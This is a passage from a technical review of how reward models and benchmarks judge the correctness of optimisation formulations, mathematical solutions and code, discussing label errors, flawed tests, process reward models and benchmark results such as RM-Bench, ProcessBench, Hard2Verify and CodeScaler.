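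The tolerance for comparing answers also affects the label. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a difference of up to 1% during training, so 530 and 533.33 would match. This tolerance allows both readings of the workshop problem, but it would also let small modelling errors through. A strict tolerance can reject a correct program. If the benchmark records the optimum as 533.33, rounded to two decimals, the exact value differs from it by about six parts in a million, so the rule of one part in a million labels the correct program "incorrect".

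Jiang and colleagues also have a language model write the training problems, which adds the risk that a problem's description may not match its formulation. The model writes both, and a solver computes the reference answer from the formulation. The reward for writing problems has three factors: whether the formulation is valid, whether the accompanying code reproduces its optimum, and whether its structure is informative. None of these measures whether the description matches the formulation. If the description left out the storage limit and the formulation included it, a program faithful to the description could be labeled "incorrect".

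Reference formulations can also be too strict. Michailidis and colleagues had to correct some from an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because they contained constraints that break symmetry. If two workers are identical, for example, a modeller may require the first to take the longer shift so that the solver doesn't search both versions of the same plan. A program that gives the longer shift to the second worker is just as good, but its plan violates the reference formulation.

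Errors of one kind or another are common in optimisation benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors in seven of them, with at least three experts confirming each case. Zhang and colleagues had optimisation faculty and doctoral students review three benchmarks four times over a month:

| Benchmark | Problems | Errors found by Xiao and colleagues | In need of correction or clarification, per Zhang and colleagues |
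|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 100 | at least 54.0% | 50% |
| NL4Opt | 289 | at least 26.4% | |
| ComplexOR | 37 | at least 24.3% | |
| Mamo, complex problems | 211 | at least 23.7% | 51% |
| NLP4LP | 269 | at least 21.7% | |
| ReSocratic | 605 | at least 16.0% | |
| Mamo, easy problems | 652 | at least 8.1% | |
| OptMATH, linear problems | | | 41% |

These figures don't give the share of wrong reference answers. Xiao and colleagues also counted descriptions with logical errors and parameters that make a problem unsolvable, and they don't report the three causes separately. Zhang and colleagues included problems that only needed clearer wording, which may be why they found about twice as many faults in the complex Mamo problems as Xiao and colleagues did. Some of Zhang and colleagues' decisions also rest on conventions. In one problem, regions with a surplus of medicine ship it to regions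 with a shortage, and the cheapest plan depends on whether a shipment may pass through a third region. The team's rule is to allow this unless the text explicitly excludes it.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* puts annotation errors at 15 to 54% and concludes that published scores are "optimistic upper bounds". Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that scores can instead be too low. The same language model, used in the same way, solved 40 to 60% of the problems in the original benchmarks and 70 to 90% after cleaning. Part of the gain may come from clearer descriptions, which make problems easier to solve as well as to mark. Even so, errors in these benchmarks seem to have caused more correct programs to be rejected than incorrect ones to be accepted.

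The two teams also repaired the benchmarks differently. Xiao and colleagues removed the faulty problems, which leaves at most 46 in IndustryOR, so each one is worth more than two percentage points of the score. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problems and corrected the answers, which keeps the benchmark larger but makes the labels depend more on the team's own judgement.

Training data have similar faults. Zhou and colleagues took the training problems for their reward model from OR-Instruct, a collection of generated optimisation problems. Zhang and colleagues solved 2,700 of the collection's problems again, taking the most frequent answer from 64 attempts by a stronger language model with expert hints. The new answer differed from the original in 602 cases. That rate, 22%, is too high to ignore, although some of the new answers may be wrong because most of the attempts can share a mistake.

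### Tests that are too weak or too strict

For code, the label depends on the tests. Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes all three, but it gives the wrong answer for 1900. More tests reduce the risk that a wrong program passes, so the extended version of MBPP gives more reliable labels than the original.

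Tests can also require something that the task didn't mention. If the tests call `is_leap_year` but the task didn't specify a name, a correct function called `leap` fails. This is a particular risk in benchmarks built from real software projects, whose tests were written for one specific solution.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a language model must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. OpenAI audited 138 of them, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject working programs, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). According to theorydelta, a guide for software developers, 35.5% of the 138 had tests that require specific function names missing from the task, and 18.8% had tests for features that the task didn't describe.

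The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which models frequently failed. Tests that reject working programs cause failures, so they will be more common in this sample than in the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of all 500. This is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. The audit also provides little evidence about wrong programs that pass, since it concentrated on tasks that models failed.

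OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks, or about 220, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI has an interest in the result because these benchmarks measure its own models, but an independent audit found similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks in the whole set are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. The estimates may differ because "broken" is a broader category than "unsolvable".

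Overly strict tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that has memorized the fix will probably use the function names that the tests require, while one that solves the problem independently may not. A reward model trained on the resulting labels could learn to score programs by how closely they resemble the original fix rather than by whether they work.

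### What random errors do to measured accuracy

Suppose a reward model's true pairwise accuracy is a, and a share e of the pairs has its labels the wrong way round, at random. The reward model agrees with the label when it is right about a correctly labelled pair or wrong about a reversed one. Its measured accuracy is therefore

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.10, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Other values are:

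| True accuracy | e = 0 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.10 | e = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Random errors pull every measured accuracy towards 50%. On average they don't change which of two reward models scores higher, but they multiply the gap between them by 1 − 2e, so detecting the same difference takes more data. If e is known, the true accuracy is (measured − e) / (1 − 2e). In the example, this is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90.

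A mistaken label on one candidate usually distorts measured accuracy less than a reversed pair does. If C is wrongly labelled "correct", pairing it with B compares two wrong programs, and neither order is right. If a share u of the "correct" labels is false, all the "incorrect" labels are right and the reward model does no better than chance on the false pairs, its measured accuracy is a(1 − u) + u/2, the same as if a share u/2 of the pairs were reversed. With a = 0.90 and u = 0.10, measured accuracy is 86%.

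### When errors flatter the reward model

Errors like C's are systematic because they follow from the way the label works. If a reward model is trained on optimum matching, its "correct" examples will include such programs, and it can learn that leaving out a constraint is acceptable. If the test labels also come from optimum matching, they will mark these programs correct too, so the test won't detect the model's mistake.

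Take 100 programs for similar problems: 45 are correct, 5 are wrong but return the right optimum, and 50 return a wrong optimum. Two reward models both rank a correct program above one with a wrong optimum 90% of the time. The first treats the five lucky programs like correct ones, and the second treats them like the other wrong ones. If neither can order programs that it treats alike better than chance, their accuracies are:

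| Reward model | Accuracy by optimum matching | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Treats lucky programs as correct | 90% | 86% |
| Treats lucky programs as wrong | 86% | 90% |

Optimum matching ranks the worse reward model first. With e = 0.05, the correction for random errors would raise the first model's score from 90% to 94%, even further from the truth. Zhou and colleagues partly protect their reward model by adding programs with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing constraint, to its training data as incorrect examples. But a test set labelled by optimum matching could penalise the reward model for rejecting such programs.

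A wrong reference answer has a similar effect on a whole problem at once. Suppose the benchmark lists 450 as the answer to the original workshop problem because its creator reversed the ratio, as candidate B does. B then gets the label "correct", and the other four get "incorrect". The earlier reward model, which gave B the highest score, would have a pairwise accuracy of 100% on this problem, compared with 67% when the reference answer is 400, or 75% if C is also marked wrong.

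A wrong reference answer doesn't affect pairwise accuracy if no candidate matches it, because the problem then has no correct-incorrect pairs and is excluded. It can affect accuracy only when some candidate repeats the benchmark's mistake, which is most likely when the mistake is easy to make. A reward model built on a similar language model may well make the same mistake.

Testing a model on clean labels can show what it learned from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on the original optimisation data, keeping only solutions that matched the recorded answers, and its score on their cleaned benchmarks fell from 68.2% to 57.9%. Training on their cleaned data raised the score to 81.7%. The two training sets differed in more than their answers, because a stronger language model had also written new solutions for the cleaned set. In another comparison, the team had that stronger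 model generate 64 solutions to each original problem and chose one that matched the original answer, even if that answer was imperfect. Training on these solutions also did worse than training on the cleaned data.

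## Can reward models recognise correct mathematics?

In general mathematics, the candidate is a written solution, and its label usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known one. A reward model could agree with these labels because it evaluates the reasoning, or because correct solutions tend to look better than incorrect ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to separate these two explanations.

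GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and each item pairs one of its correct answers with one of its incorrect answers. There are 529 mathematics items, taken from MATH, and 228 code items. Since the same model wrote both answers, a reward model cannot pick the correct one by recognising the stronger writer. One problem is to find where tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. It is undefined where arccos(x²) = π/2, at x = 0. The incorrect answer excludes x = 1 instead, although the same sentence contains the equation arccos(0) = π/2.

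### Correctness against presentation

GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting, such as headings. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a short one. In mathematics, the three versions average about 720, 500 and 320 tokens (words or parts of words), with almost no difference in length between correct and incorrect answers.

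Each item has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. In three of them, the two answers have the same style. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, and the incorrect answer has it in the three "hard" ones. A reward model that ignores style should do equally well on all three kinds. One that always picks the more elaborate answer, and chooses at random when the styles match, would get 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the same-style ones and 0% on the hard ones.

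| Reward model | Maths: easy | Maths: same style | Maths: hard | Code: easy | Code: same style | Code: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 76.2% | 60.2% | 43.0% | 69.0% | 60.5% | 48.5% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 75.5% | 71.6% | 67.0% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% | 83.9% | 50.6% | 15.5% |

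The Tülu model's preferences depend almost entirely on presentation. Skywork's model had the highest average over the whole benchmark, which also covers chat and safety, but in mathematics it usually chose the wrong solution when that solution was more elaborate. Style affected the internlm2 model's choices fairly little in mathematics but a lot in code, so a reward model's behaviour in one field is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other. Nemotron rates correctness and verbosity separately, but in mathematics and code its correctness ratings for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily.

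Not all of this is bias, because a short version leaves out working, which gives a reader less reason to trust the answer. The same-style comparisons avoid this problem, but the best of these scores on them is still only 72%.

Reward models have since improved a great deal on this benchmark. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare models of several kinds, averaging over all nine comparisons:

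| Model | How it judges | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | returns a number | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | general reasoning model used as a judge | 74.3% | 51.0% |
| RM-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | trained to reason before judging | 91.8% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained by Wang and colleagues on correct choices only | trained to reason before judging | 95.9% | 81.3% |

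The table exaggerates the advantage of reasoning, because the models that return a number date from 2024 and the models that reason are newer. On the mathematics questions of JudgeBench, another benchmark in the same comparison, the Skywork model scored 83.9% and the Qwen3 model 82.1%. That difference is probably one question, since both scores are consistent with a set of 56 questions.

A judge that reasons can also solve the problem itself and check which candidate agrees with its answer. Current language models can readily solve the problems in MATH, so the 95.9% score may reflect the judge's ability to solve problems more than its ability to find flaws in a solution. Comparing answers fails when the judge can't solve the problem, and it doesn't expose a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

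### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even marking the final answer can be difficult. A matrix, a set or a piecewise function can be written in many equivalent ways, and a program that compares expressions by fixed rules may not recognise that they are equivalent. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which such a program and the language model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Human judges sided with o3 in 94% of them. The collection contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often both were wrong.

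Labels based on final answers are also less informative about the reasoning as problems get harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training to check solutions from twelve open models step by step. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 18.8% did on MATH. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two sets of competition problems. The models are old and fairly weak, so the shares may be lower for current ones.

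How does a solution reach the right answer by the wrong route? Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs, which failed, and then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked this pair for n = 1 only and declared it the unique solution. The team calls the jump to the correct pair a "miracle step". Their annotators counted six kinds of flaw in solutions with correct answers:

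| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | testing n = 1, 2, 3 and concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | writing the correct value after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
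| Error that doesn't affect the answer | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These flaws are not equally serious. Someone could repair the division by adding a line, but a miracle step leaves no argument to repair.

Memorisation probably explains some of the miracle steps. When the team made the model answer with no working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. This is a correlation, and the team also considers other explanations, such as cues in the question that narrow down the answer.

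Larger models make the same kinds of mistake. On 32 questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, the team found flawed solutions in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The team chose these questions because they invite such errors, so the rates would be lower on ordinary problems.

### Scoring solutions against a rubric

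Mang and colleagues built a rubric reward model to detect these flaws. It reads the problem, the solution and a list of criteria written for that problem, then writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. The criteria might require the solution to check that a divisor is not zero, or to prove a claim for every n, not just for a few examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and scored a set of sample solutions, and the team trained Qwen3-4B to predict those scores.

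They compared the rubric reward model with two other ways of finding flawed solutions that reach the right answer. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the method flags. The rubric reward model scored 0.69. Qwen3-4B, given only a description of the flaws to look for, scored 0.55, and a process reward model called ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 0.38.

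The comparison favours the rubric model, because a much stronger model had already worked out what to check in each problem. The team acknowledges that it cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini. Even with this advantage, 17.6% of the solutions that got full marks were flawed.

Training on the rubric scores helped a model find more correct answers and support them with better reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on final answers and another on rubric scores, then gave each 1,024 attempts at every problem in AIME 2024. The first copy produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems, and the second did so on 62.6%. If correct answers with flawed reasoning also count, the shares are about 58% and 84%.

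Gemini judged which solutions were sound. Its judgements agreed well with those of human experts (F1 of 0.90), and the team found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. But 1,024 attempts gave it many chances to approve a flawed solution. If a model produces 100 flawed solutions with the right answer and Gemini has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each, there is a 63% chance that it approves at least one. Both shares may therefore be too high, though this wouldn't easily explain the 36-point gap.

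### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also make the right choice for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues tested this on comparisons where human experts had explained their preferences. They split each explanation into separate reasons. They then had 19 language models choose an answer and list five reasons, and measured the share of the human reasons that each list matched, which they call rationale consistency.

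In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both o3 and a smaller model, o3-mini, chose the same answer as the experts. o3's reasons included that the rejected advertisements were too long and never named the product. o3-mini's concerned emoji, clear labels and the chosen answer's claim to be "Under 100 Characters". Over the whole test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

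Rewarding only correct choices made this worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21% during training, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded reasons that matched human reasons, consistency rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

These figures don't show that reward models choose correct mathematics for the wrong reasons. The comparisons covered general conversation, code, science and several languages, and a valid reason received no credit if the experts hadn't mentioned it. The listed reasons may also differ from whatever determined the choice. In RM-Bench's mathematics, rewarding good reasons raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 92.6% to 95.7%, but a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.5%. Both models improved in code, by 4.4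 and 3.1 points. Better reasons seem to help most where a judge can't simply compute the answer.

### Finding the first wrong step

Process reward models should be better at detecting bad reasoning, but their quality depends on how the steps are labelled. People can mark each step, as they did for PRM800K, a large dataset based on MATH. A cheaper method, used for Math-Shepherd, has a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and records how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75.

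Labels estimated from continuations can be too low for a correct step if the rest of the problem is hard, and too high for an incorrect step if the continuations correct the mistake or reach the answer by luck. Miracle steps make overly high labels more likely, since a model that has memorised the answer can produce it after any step.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. In one of its 3,400 solutions, the task is to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and the tested model must identify this step. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong value, which makes them hard to judge.

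A process reward model identifies the first error as the first step whose score falls below a threshold. A general language model reads the solution and names the step. The benchmark combines accuracy on solutions with an error, a, and accuracy on solutions without one, b, as

score = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 100%, so it scores 0. A plain average would give it 50%.

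Zheng and colleagues found that the process reward models available in December 2024 mostly failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models asked to criticise each step did better, and so did a process reward model the team trained on PRM800K's human labels. Later process reward models improved. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, a result that Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hard2Verify* as the state of the art.

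The labels are less certain on difficult problems. When a solution to an Omni-MATH problem contained an error, the first three experts agreed on its position only 48% of the time, compared with 67% for GSM8K. When experts disagreed, the team added up to two more, and it discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three experts agreed. ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the solutions that are hardest to judge.

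### Checking proofs by stronger models

Pandit and colleagues made a harder test from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to these problems, and mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in them. The experts marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a claim without enough justification.

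The test has three tasks: mark each step, decide whether the whole solution is correct, and find the first error. This table gives results for some of the 29 models, using the same formula as ProcessBench:

| Model | How it judges | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | reasons at length | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasons at length | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
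| gpt-oss-120B | reasons at length | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasons at length | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | writes a judgement without long reasoning | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | writes a judgement without long reasoning | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | returns a number per step | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | returns a number per step | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |

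At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Harder problems explain only part of the drop, because Hard2Verify also uses solutions from more capable writers and defines errors more strictly. Pandit and colleagues say 37.3 is far below random guessing, which they define as 50% accuracy on both correct and incorrect solutions. That baseline is too high for this task, because solutions average about nine steps and a step picked at random would rarely be the first error.

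The weak models failed mainly by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1's results imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures are about 88% and 79%. A checker like GPT-4.1 would help little in choosing between candidates, because nearly all of them would pass.

Long reasoning seems to matter more than writing out the judgement. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3 both write their judgements, yet they did worse than the two process reward models in the table, which return only numbers. The models that reason at length did best, and reasoning for longer improved their results further. The step score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

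The advantage is less clear between models of similar size. Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 15 points on judging whole solutions but by only 2 on finding the first error, and it is a newer model. A fair test would train the same base model both ways on the same data.

Aggarwal and colleagues report a similar advantage in training. Language models trained with a reward model that reasons did better on mathematics and physics than those trained with one that only returns a number. They think this is because number-only reward models are easier to exploit. Their reward model also worked better when they trained it on answers from the language model it would later judge. That version beat the larger gpt-oss-120B, which had no such training.

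In Hard2Verify, written judges that are better at solving hard problems also tend to rank higher, which fits the idea that a judge checks a solution partly by solving the problem. Language models have become much better at mathematics since October 2025, so the best scores are probably higher now. But the solutions are also becoming harder to check. Mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions, were the easiest to catch, and those by Gemini 2.5 Pro were harder, even when Gemini was the judge.

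Each of the three models marked a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, which makes Pandit and colleagues optimistic that checking is easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison gives a model credit for every correct step it approves, even if it checks nothing. If a model wrote ten steps, six of them correct, and approved all ten, it would mark 60% of them correctly, the same share that it wrote correctly. The three models did better than this.

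### Which errors get through

Zheng and colleagues list four kinds of error: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. They didn't ask their experts to classify each error, because they considered the categories too hard to apply consistently. The evidence about which kinds of error reward models miss is therefore indirect.

Missing cases and unjustified claims seem to be among the hardest errors to catch. Pandit and colleagues examined mistakes by Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models on their test, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims without enough support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases but dealt with only one. Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps. These two examples of Seed-OSS-36B's mistakes were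 chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common such errors are.

The training results from Mang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training on rubric scores reduced miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions by 51%. Unverified assumptions fell by only 22%, from 213 to 167. Perhaps the reward model often failed to penalise them, though they may also be harder for a language model to avoid. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, possibly because the solutions became longer.

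Errors in arithmetic and algebra should be easier to catch than omissions, such as a missing case or a missing constraint in an optimisation problem, because a reader can find a written error by redoing the line. The early process reward models fit this pattern, doing better on school problems than on olympiad problems. But the two sets also differ in difficulty and length, so comparing them doesn't show whether the type of error makes the difference.

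## Can reward models tell whether code works without running it?

A reward model that only reads a program has to predict the result of running it, and some failures are much easier to predict than others. Missing brackets and undefined names are among the easier ones because they are visible in the text, whatever the program's input. A missing bracket breaks the language's syntax rules, so a parser always finds it. An undefined name takes slightly more work because the reader has to search the rest of the program for a definition.

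A failed edge case is harder to see. *CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programming exercise about a row of balls, written as a string with 1 for black and 0 for white. The program must return the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that moves all the black balls to the right. Two candidate programs are tidy, valid Python, but only one is correct. The correct one reads the string from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls it has already passed. The other applies the same rule from right to left, so it counts the swaps that would move the black balls to the left.

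For the input 101, both programs return 1. For 100, the correct program returns 2 and the wrong one returns 0. To tell them apart without running them, a reader has to think of an input like 100 and follow the counter through each program, or work out what the counter means.

Finding an input that exposes a wrong program gets harder as the program gets closer to being right. If a program fails 70% of the possible tests, five tests picked at random expose it 99.8% of the time. If it fails only 20%, five tests expose it 67% of the time, even if the reader works through all of them correctly.

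Reading code can also reveal faults that the available tests miss. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a program must count the ways to plant a flowerbed for any n from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes them all. The number of steps it takes roughly doubles with each of the 2n − 2 places in the bed, from tens of thousands at n = 9 to about 10¹⁷ at n = 30, which is too many to finish in a reasonable time. A programmer can see this from the code, but a reward model trained on the results of these tests would learn to rate the program as correct.

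### Learning from executed programs

CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues' reward model, returns one number for a program. To get training data, the team trained a language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to solve 24,000 programming problems from the DeepCoder collection, rewarding it when a program passed every test. The model wrote eight programs per problem during training. The team took programs from the last 150 of the 250 training steps and paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one, producing 52,574 pairs. They then trained an existing general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

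The quality of the tests affected how useful the reward model was for training. DeepCoder keeps a problem only if it has at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all. In KodCode, a language model wrote the tests. A language model trained with the reward model built from KodCode pairs solved 11.6% of a set of Codeforces competition problems, compared with 16.0% for one trained with the DeepCoder version.

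It is less clear that a program must pass every test to count as correct. For AceCodeRM, a code reward model from 2025, a pass rate above 80% counts as correct. Zhu and colleagues compared a 70% threshold with strict labels, which require a program to pass every test, and concluded that strict labels work better. Language models trained with the strict version averaged 38.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for the looser version. But that difference comes from MBPP, where the strict version led by almost 5 points. The looser version did better on two of the other three benchmarks. In best-of-8 selection, the strict version led on all four, by less than a point on each.

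Replacing tests with a learned score creates a new risk, because a program that would crash at once might still get a high score. CodeScaler has three protections against this:

- About 30% of the training data consists of extra pairs in which the worse candidate is a program for a different problem. This discourages the reward model from rewarding good-looking code that ignores the question.
- The system takes code from an answer only if the answer contains exactly one block of code and that block parses. Otherwise it replaces the code with an empty string. Parsing doesn't find undefined names, so the reward model still has to notice those.
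- During training, invalid code gets a reward of 0, and valid code with raw score r gets ln(1 + eʳ), which is always above 0.

The formula is necessary because raw scores have no fixed minimum. If a valid program scored −2, invalid code given a 0 would rank above it. The formula turns −2 into 0.13 and leaves high scores almost unchanged, so 10.94 stays at 10.94. It doesn't change the order of valid programs.

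A language model trained with the original Skywork model averaged 29.3%. Adding the code extraction and the formula raised the average to 32.0%, and using CodeScaler instead raised it to 38.6%. Training directly on test results gave 37.0%, so CodeScaler's scores worked slightly better for training than the kind of labels CodeScaler had been trained on. With a larger language model, the lead was 4.2 points.

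When all eight programs for a problem fail, test results give them the same reward, and the language model learns nothing from that problem. CodeScaler still ranks the eight, so it can give the model something to learn from even if it doesn't predict correctness better than tests do. The ranking did not seem to become misleading with longer training, since both the score and the true pass rate kept rising over 650 steps.

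### What the accuracy figures leave out

Zhu and colleagues measured CodeScaler's accuracy on records with known execution labels from Qwen3-8B-Base's training on DeepCoder. CodeScaler scored a random correct program higher than a random incorrect one 87.9% of the time. The team doesn't say whether both programs were written for the same problem, so part of this accuracy may reflect the difference between easy and hard problems.

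Correct programs had a mean score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. The team reports that this gap equals 1.71 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 4.2 points. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with that spread, about 20% of incorrect programs score above the midpoint between the means, 7.4, and about 20% of correct ones score below it. Both ball programs fall on the wrong side of that midpoint. CodeScaler gave the correct one 4.0 and the incorrect one 7.5.

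Within each group of programs for the same problem, the one CodeScaler scored highest was correct 79.8% of the time. This is the most relevant figure for selection, but it lacks a baseline. Suppose every group had at least one correct program. CodeScaler then achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice if a random choice would have been right 60% of the time, or about 71% of it if a random choice would have been right 30% of the time.

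All three figures probably overstate how well CodeScaler would do on new code. The test programs came from the same language model and the same collection of problems as the training pairs, and the team doesn't report reserving any problems for the test. CodeScaler may therefore have trained on some of the test programs, or on very similar ones.

### New problems and new writers

A fairer test uses other language models and other problems. Zhu and colleagues had two language models from outside the Qwen family write eight programs for each of 239 problems from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Converted from percentages, the numbers of problems solved were:

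| Language model | Single program | Chosen by Skywork | Chosen by AceCodeRM-7B | Chosen by CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 44 | 52 | 57 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 47 | 48 | 52 |

CodeScaler clearly helped, adding 16 and 14 solved problems. Its lead over AceCodeRM was only 3 and 4 problems, which could easily be luck. The team doesn't report how often at least one of the eight programs was correct, so we can't tell what share of the possible gain CodeScaler achieved.

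Reading code can also be faster than testing it. In another comparison, CodeScaler selected programs about as well as a method that writes and runs eight tests per problem. On Codeforces problems, CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem, while the test-based method took 3.20 seconds.

On an independent benchmark, CodeScaler's extra training made almost no difference to how well it judged functional correctness (whether a program does what the task asks). *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs. On the functional correctness pairs, CodeScaler chose the better program 87.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the Skywork model it was trained from. About half of these pairs are correct and buggy versions of competition programs, which should suit CodeScaler. Others come from bug fixes in real projects, where several language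 models confirmed the purpose of the change but nobody necessarily ran the code.

The two models differed more when they had to rank a long list. Paul and colleagues collected 40 programs per problem from a mix of language models, ran them, and checked how well each reward model placed fully correct programs in its top ten. A random order would score at least 25%. For Python, the results were:

| Reward model | Functional correctness, pairs | Correct programs in top ten | Correlation with pass rates |
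|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 97.4% | 0.50 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 96.4% | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 91.4% | 0.39 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 29.3% | 0.13 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 35.5% | −0.01 |

Athene-RM-70B did as well as CodeScaler at comparing pairs, but it ranked long lists not much better than random. High pairwise accuracy on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can pick a working program from many.

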